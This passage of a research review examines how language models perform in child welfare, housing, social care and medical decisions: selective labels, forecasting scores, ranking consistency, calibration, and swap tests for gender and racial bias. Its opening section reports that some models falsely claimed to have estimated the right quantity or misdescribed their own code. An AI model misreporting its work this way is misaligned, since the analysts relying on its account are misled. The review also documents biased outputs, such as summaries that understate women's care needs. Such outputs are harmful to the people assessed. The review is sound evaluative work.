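| No hint | Six tested in August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Five newer, tested in September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Least detailed plain-language hint | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Least detailed plain-language hint | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

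The newer models can clearly use the method, but they seldom did so without a hint on the child welfare and health data. Even the prompt without a hint stated that families whose cases the county investigated were referred for counselling and home visits. The plain-language hint added that screening a case in "may have protective effects". An analyst who thinks to write that has already noticed the problem, so the results without a hint better indicate how the models perform when nobody has noticed it.

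The newer models also differed from one another. Without a hint, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the child welfare task 24 of 30 times. GPT-6 Astra never passed, although 28 of its 30 explanations described the problem. Across the newer models, 57% of the child welfare responses mentioned the problem but did not deal with it in the code. Most of these said that the code did not predict what would happen without help, which helps an analyst who reads the explanation but not a social worker who later sees only the score. False claims were rarer. With the plain-language hints, 8.1% of the older models' responses wrongly claimed to have estimated the right quantity or misdescribed their code, compared with 0.15% of the newer models'.

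Responses with correct code were not always careful. When the prompt told the newer models to train only on people who got no help, just 21% of the passing responses named any assumption behind that method. A model trained this way on the invented council's records would produce a confident figure for high-risk families, even though its training data included no high-risk family that went unsupported. In the health task, a passing response still predicted cost, so it could repeat the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

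The models may have scored high on the jobs task because the data, which are well known among researchers who study cause and effect, appeared in their training material. The child welfare records were synthetic, and another language model did the scoring, though on the main measure it agreed with a human scorer in 104 of 105 checks on newer models. The study tested code for a predictor, which is a different task from advising on one family. Still, it gives a social worker reason to ask explicitly what help the families in the old files received.

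### Cases nobody opened

Some outcomes are missing from the records. Suppose a council receives 1,000 referrals, opens 400 and finds serious harm in 100 of those. It closes the other 600 without a visit. The rate of harm in the opened cases is 25%, but the rate across all 1,000 could be from 10%, if every child in the closed cases was safe, to 70%, if none was. If the council's staff are no worse than chance at choosing which cases to open, the rate in the closed cases is 25% or less, and the overall rate is between 10% and 25%. However, that narrower range relies on the staff's judgement, which a model might be brought in to improve.

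The selective labels problem affects any outcome that only a particular decision can reveal. As *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes, placement in foster care appears only among cases that a hotline has screened in for investigation, which is why Coston and colleagues trained their models on re-referral.

The missing outcomes make some disagreements between a tool and staff easier to test than others. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem while working for a small-loans company. If a loan officer had approved an application that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the officer or the software was right, but if the officer had refused one that the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. In child protection, a council can check a tool's advice to close cases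 that its staff opened, but not its advice to open cases that they closed, which may include children whom a better tool would have found.

A developer can ignore the closed cases and test the tool on the rest, but the results may not hold for all cases. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers found that tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. A developer can also try to fill in the missing outcomes from opened cases that look the same on paper. But the staff may have closed one case because the health visitor sounded reassured on the telephone, and opened another because she didn't. If nobody wrote that down, the two files will look the same even though the children's situations differ. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*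 (2023) explains that this error can remain however large the sample is. A language model that reads free-text notes might recover some of these reasons, but only those that somebody recorded.

Using a model to choose which cases to open can make its mistakes permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a cycle in which the outcome becomes visible only when the model's score passes a threshold. If a model wrongly rates babies living with grandparents as safe, the council will stop opening their cases and will not see the new outcomes that could reveal the error.

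### Getting the missing outcomes

Deciding by lottery who gets help is the most reliable way to learn what would have happened without it. The two groups then differ only by chance, including in ways that nobody recorded. When a support programme has too few places, a lottery among similar families may be fair as well as informative. But no council could use a lottery to decide whether to protect a baby who is losing weight. The records also contain the least information about life without help for the families at highest risk.

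A council can instead randomly choose which referrals come with a tool's advice and let its staff make every decision. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that does this. Suppose staff handle 1,000 referrals with the advice and 1,000 without it, and open 400 cases in each group. They find 120 harmed children with the advice and 100 without it. Because the referrals were assigned at random, both groups contained about the same number of harmed children, so staff missed about 20 fewer with the advice. The council can estimate this difference without knowing how many were missed in either group. For a tool that decided alone, the same trial gives only a range for the difference, because the tool would open some cases that no member of staff opened.

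Cases are sometimes assigned to staff almost at random. If referrals go to whoever is on duty, some will reach a cautious social worker who opens most cases and others a colleague who closes many. The cautious worker's cases reveal outcomes that would have stayed hidden if the colleague had closed them. This works only if the duty rota is unrelated to the difficulty of the cases, and it reveals nothing about cases that everybody closes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records leave nothing out. They propose training the model to treat a kind of case as low-risk if experienced staff consistently close it. In later simulations of hotline screening, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021)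 found that a method of this type did best in all but one of the situations tested. However, if the staff all misjudge a certain kind of case, the model will learn the same error.

Finding a shared blind spot requires looking at cases that everyone would close. The council with 600 closed referrals could choose 30 at random and visit the families. If it found serious harm in three, it could estimate that 10% of the closed cases involved serious harm, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. The visits would take staff away from families they already had reason to worry about, and most of the 30 families would face questions about their children only because they were chosen at random.

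## How accurate and consistent models are when tested alone

Researchers can also test a language model on old cases. They give the model what staff knew at the time, ask what happened next or what staff should have done, and score the answers. No professional acts on the advice, so these tests measure how reliable the model is but not how much people rely on it.

### Forecasts about twelve referrals

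Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, gave ChatGPT 12 anonymised referrals that an English council had received in 2020. The council had assessed nine and taken no further action on the other three. In one referral, a mental health nurse was worried about an 11-year-old, Aadesh (not his real name). His uncle was using drugs in the family home, and there was violence between the uncle and the boy's mother.

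For each referral, ChatGPT gave probabilities for the answers to five questions. Two were always how the council would first respond and what kind of plan, if any, the child would be on within 12 weeks, each with four possible answers. The other three were yes-or-no questions specific to the case, such as whether a child called Aadesh would come into care within six months. In an earlier survey, 581 social workers had made 21,193 judgements about the same referrals.

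Wilkins and Benett marked the answers with the Brier score, a measure that began in weather forecasting:

BS = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ (fₜᵢ − oₜᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, fₜᵢ is the forecaster's probability for option i of question t, and oₜᵢ is 1 if that option happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2. Suppose a social worker gives 12% to no further action, 60% to an assessment, 2% to emergency removal and 26% to something else, and the council carries out an assessment. The score is 0.12² + (0.60 − 1)² + 0.02² + 0.26², or about 0.24. The paper's worked example gives 0.32 for this forecast because it adds the probabilities of the three wrong options before squaring, so the published scores may not follow the formula exactly.

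What counts as a good score depends on the number of options. Assigning 50% to each of two options always scores 0.5, the figure the paper gives for random guessing. Assigning 25% to each of four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each referral has two four-option questions and three yes-or-no questions, so assigning equal probabilities to the options in each question would give an average score of 0.60 under the formula.

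ChatGPT's mean score was 0.42, compared with 0.49 for the social workers. The paper reports that ChatGPT did better on 11 of the 12 referrals, although its table shows a tie to two decimal places on one of them. The difference in means was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), but with so few referrals, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Individual social workers' Brier scores ranged from 0.22 to 1.55, so the best were far more accurate than ChatGPT. The Brier score heavily penalises confident wrong forecasts, so a few people who make them can worsen the mean. ChatGPT could therefore beat the mean without beating the typical social worker. A small team might be a fairer comparison. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and it usually scores better, so a council could probably improve on 0.49 by averaging several social workers'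 estimates.

Of the 60 questions, 34 were about official steps, such as holding a strategy meeting or taking the child into care. A forecaster can do well on these by knowing how councils usually behave, but a correct forecast that the council will close a case is not evidence that it should. The study tested GPT-3.5, which is long outdated, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. It would be worth repeating the study with a current model and more questions about how the children fared.

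### Ranking people for housing

Wilkins and Benett put each question to ChatGPT only once, so their results can't show whether it would have answered the same way again. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested consistency with real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Each household had answered dozens of questions, such as where they slept most often and how long ago they last had a stable home. The city's services turn these answers into official scores, including the VI-SPDAT, to help decide who should get housing first.

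Language models are poor at ranking hundreds of households at once, so the researchers built the rankings from pairs. They sampled about 40% of all possible pairs and asked a model which household in each should get transitional housing, a scarce longer-term place with support, and which should get emergency shelter. A method called Rank Centrality then combined the choices into a ranking. It uses a random walk between households, in which steps tend towards the household the model chose. The more time the walk spends at a household, the higher that household ranks.

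Two small models each went through the whole process twice. The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of households and d is the difference between a household's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and exactly reversed ones give −1.

| Group | Llama 3 8B, first run against second | DeepSeek 7B, first run against second | Model rankings against the VI-SPDAT |
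|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

Suppose 100 households are competing for 20 places. If the two rankings follow a standard bell-curve pattern, a correlation of 0.25 means that only about six of the 20 households chosen in the first run would be chosen again in the second, compared with four by chance. Even at 0.48, the highest correlation in the table, about nine would be chosen again.

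A family could therefore get a home or stay in a shelter depending on which run of the model the service used. Nothing about the family would explain the result, so an appeal would have no reason to dispute. A lottery would be just as arbitrary, but everyone would know it was a lottery, and the service could give each household the same chance. Staff who receive a ranked list, however, are likely to assume that the people at the top need housing most.

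The low agreement with official scores is harder to interpret, because critics of the VI-SPDAT argue that it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. The prompt also didn't tell the models to put the most vulnerable households first, so they may have applied a different principle. The researchers then checked which rankings best predicted who received intensive housing support. For single adults, a randomly chosen recipient ranked above a randomly chosen non-recipient about 69% of the time under the VI-SPDAT, compared with 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance, partly because housing also depends on what is available that week.

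A separate test measured agreement between eight mostly larger models, each of which judged ten pairs of households ten times. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the higher-risk one. Either choice is defensible, because housing may work best for lower-risk households but higher-risk households are in greater danger. A service that chose a model for its price could therefore change which households it prioritises without noticing.

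Repeated answers about the same pair were mostly stable in this test, so the unstable rankings may be partly due to the small models and long questionnaires. Current models may well be more stable. Pokharel and colleagues used small models for the rankings because they had to keep the records on their own computers for confidentiality, and other services may face the same constraint.

### Tracking progress in child welfare files

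A Canadian child welfare agency had similar confidentiality concerns. It worried that some families stayed involved with it for too long, and it wanted to know whether a language model could track their progress. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 6,031 case notes from 100 families. Each family had a service plan listing activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The model had to decide whether each note showed work or progress on an activity. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about the difficult ones.

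The model and the researcher agreed on 80% of the notes from the shortest cases, which lasted up to 145 days. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, so the study also reported Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 50%. Kappa for the shortest cases was therefore about (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. It fell to 0.40 for cases of 233 to 387 days and was 0.47 for the longest ones. Most of the decline came from false alarms. The model marked 27% of irrelevant notes as relevant in the shortest cases and 47% in the 233-to-387-day group, but it missed 13% to 15% of relevant notes at every case length.

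Some errors came from misunderstanding the notes. According to one note, a mother was in hospital and staff had put her on a "Form 1", which is used in Ontario to hold someone for a psychiatric assessment. The model did not connect this with the activity on mental health services in her plan. When an activity required a "safety plan", the model tended to count any mention of safety. The researchers had also removed people's names, which made it harder to tell which parent had done something. Better prompts, a larger model or a list of local abbreviations might fix many of these errors.

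Other notes were difficult for people too. One plan called for separated parents to work with a family mediator, but they argued so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them. Colleagues explained that managers might not count this as progress on the plan, because mediation was not the caseworker's job, while frontline staff might see it as part of building trust with the family. A model can answer yes or no, but there is no agreed answer to check it against.

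In the longest cases, the plan often went out of date. For example, a parent might be placed under house arrest, so an activity about visiting the children no longer made sense. The model could still help by sorting notes into themes such as health, custody and conflict. If many notes concern matters outside the plan, a manager has reason to review it. However, the researchers only spot-checked the theme labels, and staff would still have to decide what the family now needs.

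### Diagnosis and treatment

Medical tests are larger and include much newer models. Scores have also risen so fast that older results are mainly of historical interest. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview five cases about how to manage a patient's care. Its median score was 86%, compared with 42% for the earlier GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using conventional resources. They also tested the related o1 model on real patients from a Boston emergency department. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the published figures show that the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the doctors.

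In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that diagnoses cases in stages, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The system chooses what to ask, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results come in. On 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, it was right about 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could look things up, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

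The system has one model play five roles, including one that looks for flaws in the leading diagnosis. In one case, a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders. The five-role system linked the bleeding gums to the patient's stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. Journals choose such cases because they are unusual, so the results may not carry over to general practice, where most patients have common conditions.

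*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary illnesses. Its 150 fictional Polish cases reflected conditions common in the national health system. Eight doctors and several AI systems questioned a simulated patient by text, then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina, one of the systems tested, but clinicians from outside the company wrote the cases.

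| | Main diagnosis correct | Treatment score out of 100 | Treatment rated poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight doctors | 57.0% | 61.2 | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 62.9 | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 73.2 | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 86.6 | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 82.4 | 6.0% |
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 83.7 | 7.3% |

The doctors had about six hours to complete 30 cases each, by text and without reference books, so the test probably understates what they can do. The reviewers could also see whether an answer came from a doctor or from Doctorina. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain. The general models also differed from each other, with Gemini's treatment plans scoring about the same as the doctors' and Claude Opus 5's scoring 25 points higher.

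A correct diagnosis was also only weakly related to a good treatment plan. In 23 cases, Doctorina got the main diagnosis right but scored below "good" on its plan for tests or treatment. A doctor who confirms the diagnosis therefore still has to check the plan.

All five AI systems got the main diagnosis right in 70 cases, and all five got it wrong in eight. In the other 72, whether the diagnosis was right depended on which system the doctor used. Doctorina was much more consistent between runs than the housing rankings were. But when the researchers ran the same 150 cases through it again, the second run changed whether the main diagnosis was correct in 15% of them.

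### Harm from missing advice

A list of good suggestions can be dangerous if it leaves out an urgent one. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 100 cases adapted from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, specialists and other doctors rated how much harm could come from taking or omitting each action on a long list. The updated results cover 20 recent models and four medical search tools.

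Following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest an essential test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the weakest model. However, the automatic marking often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Some of these omissions might be obvious to an experienced doctor.

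The researchers also changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an unrelated illness in the patient's past, and every model's performance fell. The specialists had approved these changes in advance, so the drop was a clear failure of consistency. This kind of inconsistency matters more in practice than variation between identical runs, because two doctors will rarely describe the same patient in the same words. Swap tests make the same kind of change to attributes such as gender.

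### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A professional could cope with an unreliable model more easily if it were confident only when it was right. To test this, researchers ask a model how sure it is of each answer, group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

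Each group b contains n_b of the N answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 24 are right. The first group's accuracy is 70%, which is 20 percentage points below the model's confidence, and the second group's accuracy matches it at 60%. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

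*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, points out that the confidence a model states is generated text. A model may have learned how people express confidence without learning how often they are right. This explains how a model could be badly calibrated, but it doesn't prove that every model is, because developers can train or adjust models to give better estimates.

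*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that no way of wording the prompt consistently improved calibration. Asking the same question several times and using the level of agreement between the answers as the confidence score worked better than asking the model how sure it was. This takes more computation, and a model that repeats the same mistake will still look confident.

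*Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence could not usefully separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence. A doctor could learn to adjust for a model that was reliably right 70% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, but could not use stated confidence to decide which answers to check if it were the same for right and wrong answers.

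The comparison of prompts and repeated questions averaged results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and *Just how sure are you?* tested models with 4 billion and 7 billion. These findings may not apply to the much larger models that many doctors use, but a model that is better at diagnosis is not necessarily better at estimating probabilities. Brodeur and colleagues found that, on five cases that 553 clinicians had also answered, o1-preview estimated the chance of disease about as well as GPT-4 and was clearly better on only one test. Before relying on a model's percentages, a service should check them against its own cases.

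### Facts outside the record and the person reading the answer

The emergency department test comes closest to real work, because o1 used the notes that staff had written at the time. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that o1 beat two experienced doctors using only the electronic records and the limited information available then. But staff had already examined the patients, decided what mattered and written it down. The doctors also worked from the records, so neither they nor o1 could notice that a patient looked greyer than an hour ago or glanced at her husband before answering.

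Tests with simulated patients also leave out the problem of unreliable answers. In the Polish study, the patient answered truthfully from a fixed set of facts. A real patient may forget a medicine or hide how much he drinks, and a frightened mother may tell a social worker that everything is fine. If the professional doubts such an answer but doesn't record the doubt, the model will have only the reassuring answer to work from. Testing the model on more records that omit these doubts won't reveal the problem.

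The tests also leave out the person who reads the answer. Suppose one model is wrong in ten cases out of 100, but eight of its mistakes are so odd that a social worker catches and corrects them. Another is wrong in only five, but all five mistakes seem plausible and she accepts them. If she follows the correct advice from both, she makes two wrong decisions with the first model and five with the second, even though the second is more accurate. Finding out which mistakes professionals catch requires trials in which they use the advice.

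## How bias in case records carries into model output

A model's mistakes do more harm when they mainly affect one group of people. Suppose the 83-year-old woman with the painful hip has a male neighbour of the same age who also takes most of an hour to wash and is in pain afterwards. If his summary reads "unable to wash without significant pain" and hers reads "manages her own washing despite some discomfort", he may qualify for care and she may not. The summaries are biased if the difference comes from the neighbours' gender rather than their needs.

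### Four routes into the output

Every model learns from general text which descriptions tend to go with which people, including stereotypes. This is easiest to see when the model has no record to work from. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, seven models invented health records for patients across 20 diseases. In the records from Llama 2 (2023), the mix of men and women differed significantly from the real figures for every disease except prostate cancer and preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested for a stereotype more relevant to social work, the tendency to see Black girls as older and less innocent than they are. The models showed this bias in every scenario, including ones about presumed guilt and punishment at school, though its strength varied by model.

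A developer may also train a model further on a service's own records to teach it the local vocabulary, but this teaches it the writers' habits too. If staff wrote "coping" more often about women than about equally disabled men, the model becomes more likely to write "coping" after "she". Recorded outcomes can also add bias, for example when developers use cost as a proxy for need.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined ClinicalBERT, an older kind of model that was trained on American hospital notes and fills in missing words instead of writing replies. It inserted eight combinations of race and gender into 98 sentences from real notes, compared the probabilities of certain words, and found 17 statistically significant differences. ClinicalBERT was trained on general text before the notes, so the notes may not be the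 source of all 17. Some councils keep their records out of model training. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a public record of the tool its adult social care staff use, reports that the contract forbids the supplier to train models on the council's data.

Bias in a prompt can affect a model's output even if the model learned no bias in training. If a social worker's notes understate a woman's needs, a model's faithful summary of the notes will understate them too. Experiments on stigmatising language, described below, measure how much the wording of a note affects model output.

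Finally, a model's output can become part of the case record. Newcastle's staff check the model's draft and then copy it into the case system as the official note. The next model to summarise the file will read that note along with everything people wrote. Researchers have measured how errors carry over in this way, but their experiment did not compare groups of people.

### The swap test

Researchers seldom find a man and a woman with identical needs and identical notes, so they create matched records for a swap test. The tester takes many records and, in a copy of each, changes every sign of one attribute, such as gender. "Mrs Smith" becomes "Mr Smith", "she" becomes "he" and "lady" becomes "gentleman". The tester discards records in which the change makes no sense, such as one that mentions a pregnancy, then gives both versions of the rest to the same model with the same instructions and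 compares the two sets of outputs.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, takes the underlying definition of fairness from Kusner and colleagues. A model is fair to a person of gender a, whose record otherwise contains x, if for every possible output y:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Here A is the person's actual gender, Ŷ(a) is the output when the record gives that gender, and Ŷ(a′) is the output when it gives the other one.

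Because answers vary between runs, the definition compares probabilities, and a single pair of answers is weak evidence. Suppose a model recommends funding in a share p of its runs on the man's version and a share q of its runs on the woman's. If the runs are independent, the two answers differ in a share p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) of pairs, which is the flip rate. At p = q = 0.9, the flip rate is 18%, even though the model treats the two versions alike. The tester therefore also has to compare repeated runs of each version to measure the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the record stays the same.

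The flip rate can also hide a real bias. If the model funds the man's version with probability p = 0.9 and the woman's with probability q = 0.8, the flip rate is 26%, while the noise floor is 18% for the man's version and 32% for the woman's, or 25% on average. In general, the flip rate exceeds the average floor by only (p − q)², so a ten-point gap in funding rates adds one percentage point. The direction of the flips shows the bias more clearly, since the model funds only the man in 18% of pairs and only the woman in 8%.

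Young and Matthews (2026) write in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that few audits report a noise floor. They cite a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. They also recommend using several names for each group when names signal race, because a single name may have associations of its own. Some testers add a detail instead of swapping one. For example, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a phrase about a topic such as housing or insurance to a case that had no such phrase. The answer may then change partly because the case contains an extra phrase, regardless of its subject.

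### Summaries of older people's care records

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE) and a former social work manager, ran a swap test on real care records from a London council, dated 2010 to 2020. Each was a "pen portrait", a social worker's description of an older person's needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman left out portraits that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, and used Llama 3 to write a version of each remaining portrait with the gender swapped. A program then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences, with the same number of words in each, apart from words like "man" and "woman". This left 617 people, with an average age of 82.5.

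Four models summarised both versions: Llama 3 (Meta, 2024), Gemma (Google, 2024) and, as benchmarks, BART (Meta, 2019) and T5 (Google, 2019). Each model used six different length limits, which makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives the number of pairs as 29,616, but that is the number of individual summaries.

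Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. One was sentiment, using separate programs to rate how positive each sentence was. Rickman dropped one program because it scored the original portraits differently when only the gender changed. The remaining two both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. On scales from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.042 on one measure, equivalent to about four more positive sentences in every hundred, and 0.007 on the other. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on either measure. BART and T5 showed small differences, and BART's went in opposite directions on the two measures. A positive tone is not necessarily good for the person, since leaving out an illness can make a summary sound more cheerful.

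The next comparison was based on counts of words related to four themes. The original portraits used these words equally often for both genders, so any difference in the summaries came from the models.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Difference | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | +4.7% | 13,696 | 13,618 | −0.6% |
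| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8.1% | 2,930 | 2,912 | −0.6% |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | +9.9% | 1,854 | 1,844 | −0.5% |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 0.0% | 14,958 | 14,767 | −1.3% |

Gemma's differences in the top three rows were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were.

Rickman also counted individual words, and accepted a difference only if it passed two statistical tests. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. "Despite" was more common for women (753 times, against 478 for men), often in sentences about how well they managed despite an impairment. In Llama 3's summaries, no word's frequency differed significantly by gender. Gemma's use of "unable" matters in England because the Care Act test depends on which outcomes a person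 is unable to achieve.

One pair of Gemma's summaries described an 84-year-old living alone. In the man's summary, he "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary reads: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager deciding whom to see first would probably choose the man.

Gemma seldom added illnesses to the men's summaries. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and, across the four models, found only 18 cases in which a summary named a condition missing from the original. The differences came mostly from what Gemma left out about women.

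The average differences in the themes are modest, and many women would have received a summary as full as the man's, but the effect on one person can be much larger. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications. In a working paper with the same title, Rickman reports a similar pattern in about 400 invented case notes, so the result does not depend on one council's records. The differences appeared with Gemma but not with Llama 3.

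The bias may depend on the model, however. The versions Rickman tested were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and developers have since released several generations of larger ones. Full case files are also much longer than 500 words. Nobody has published a list of the models that councils use, and Newcastle's record names the supplier of its summarising model, OpenAI, but not the version. Rickman's results therefore show that two models of the same generation can differ sharply on the same records, but a council cannot use them to determine whether its own tool is biased.

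### Recommendations about patients

Medical researchers have applied swap tests like Rickman's to recommendations rather than summaries. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on emergency triage, which sorts patients by urgency. It used records from a Boston hospital to create 9,346 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's gender and first name. The share of pairs in which the model's recommendation changed ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

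Nemotron's flips went almost equally in both directions, with men slightly more likely to receive the less urgent rating. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent rating to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, and for Gemini-3-Flash the ratio was 1.34. A hospital that looked only at flip rates would reject Nemotron, which was inconsistent for both sexes, and could overlook DeepSeek's bias against women.

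The same researchers found no such pattern in their study of pain treatment, which also covered race. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six invented cases and 50 written by clinicians. Some cases stated the patient's race and sex, and others signalled them only through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and pain severity ratings were equivalent to within one point out of ten. The results for strong painkillers were less certain, and a smaller study of four models in the same paper could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points between groups. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

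Other audits have found differences by race, housing and income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes one by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Unnecessary procedures have risks, and an unnecessary mental health assessment can be insulting.

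*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews also review a triage audit that took patients' outcomes into account. In that audit, mentioning homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

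These results partly conflict, and one reason may be that some cases are more ambiguous than others. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on police calls in English and Mandarin. Bias appeared when it was unclear how serious the incident was, and largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. One of the invented pain cases was a broken thigh bone, which leaves little doubt that the patient is in pain. A neglect referral is usually much less clear, so a good result on clear medical cases may not carry over to social work.

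*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, covers 16 studies of gender bias, 15 of which found it. Many of the studies tested early GPT models or the older BERT, so the count is weak evidence about a current product, especially as few audits measured how often a model's answer changes by chance.

### Stigmatising language in the record

A related kind of test changes only the tone of the patient's note. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with four conditions, including sickle cell disease and fibromyalgia, a painful condition that no laboratory test can confirm. They inserted up to 21 phrases that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, and left the vital signs and test results unchanged. For example, a man who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note "is insisting"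 on it in the stigmatising version.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose from four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine tended to recommend less treatment after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the decisions, and further sentences shifted them more. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms lowered the treatment scores most. Changing the patient's name, age, gender or race had a much smaller effect than changing the tone of the note.

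Some of the phrases changed the facts as well as the tone. A careful doctor might treat a patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" differently from one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The scoring also assumes that the most intensive option is the best. The study is good evidence that wording affects models' recommendations, but it probably overstates how much of that effect is unjustified.

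Child protection files have equivalent phrases, such as "refused to engage" and "failed to attend". A mother who "failed to attend" three appointments may have had no money for the bus. If the file omits this, neither a model nor a new social worker can take it into account.

### How wording affects the people who read it

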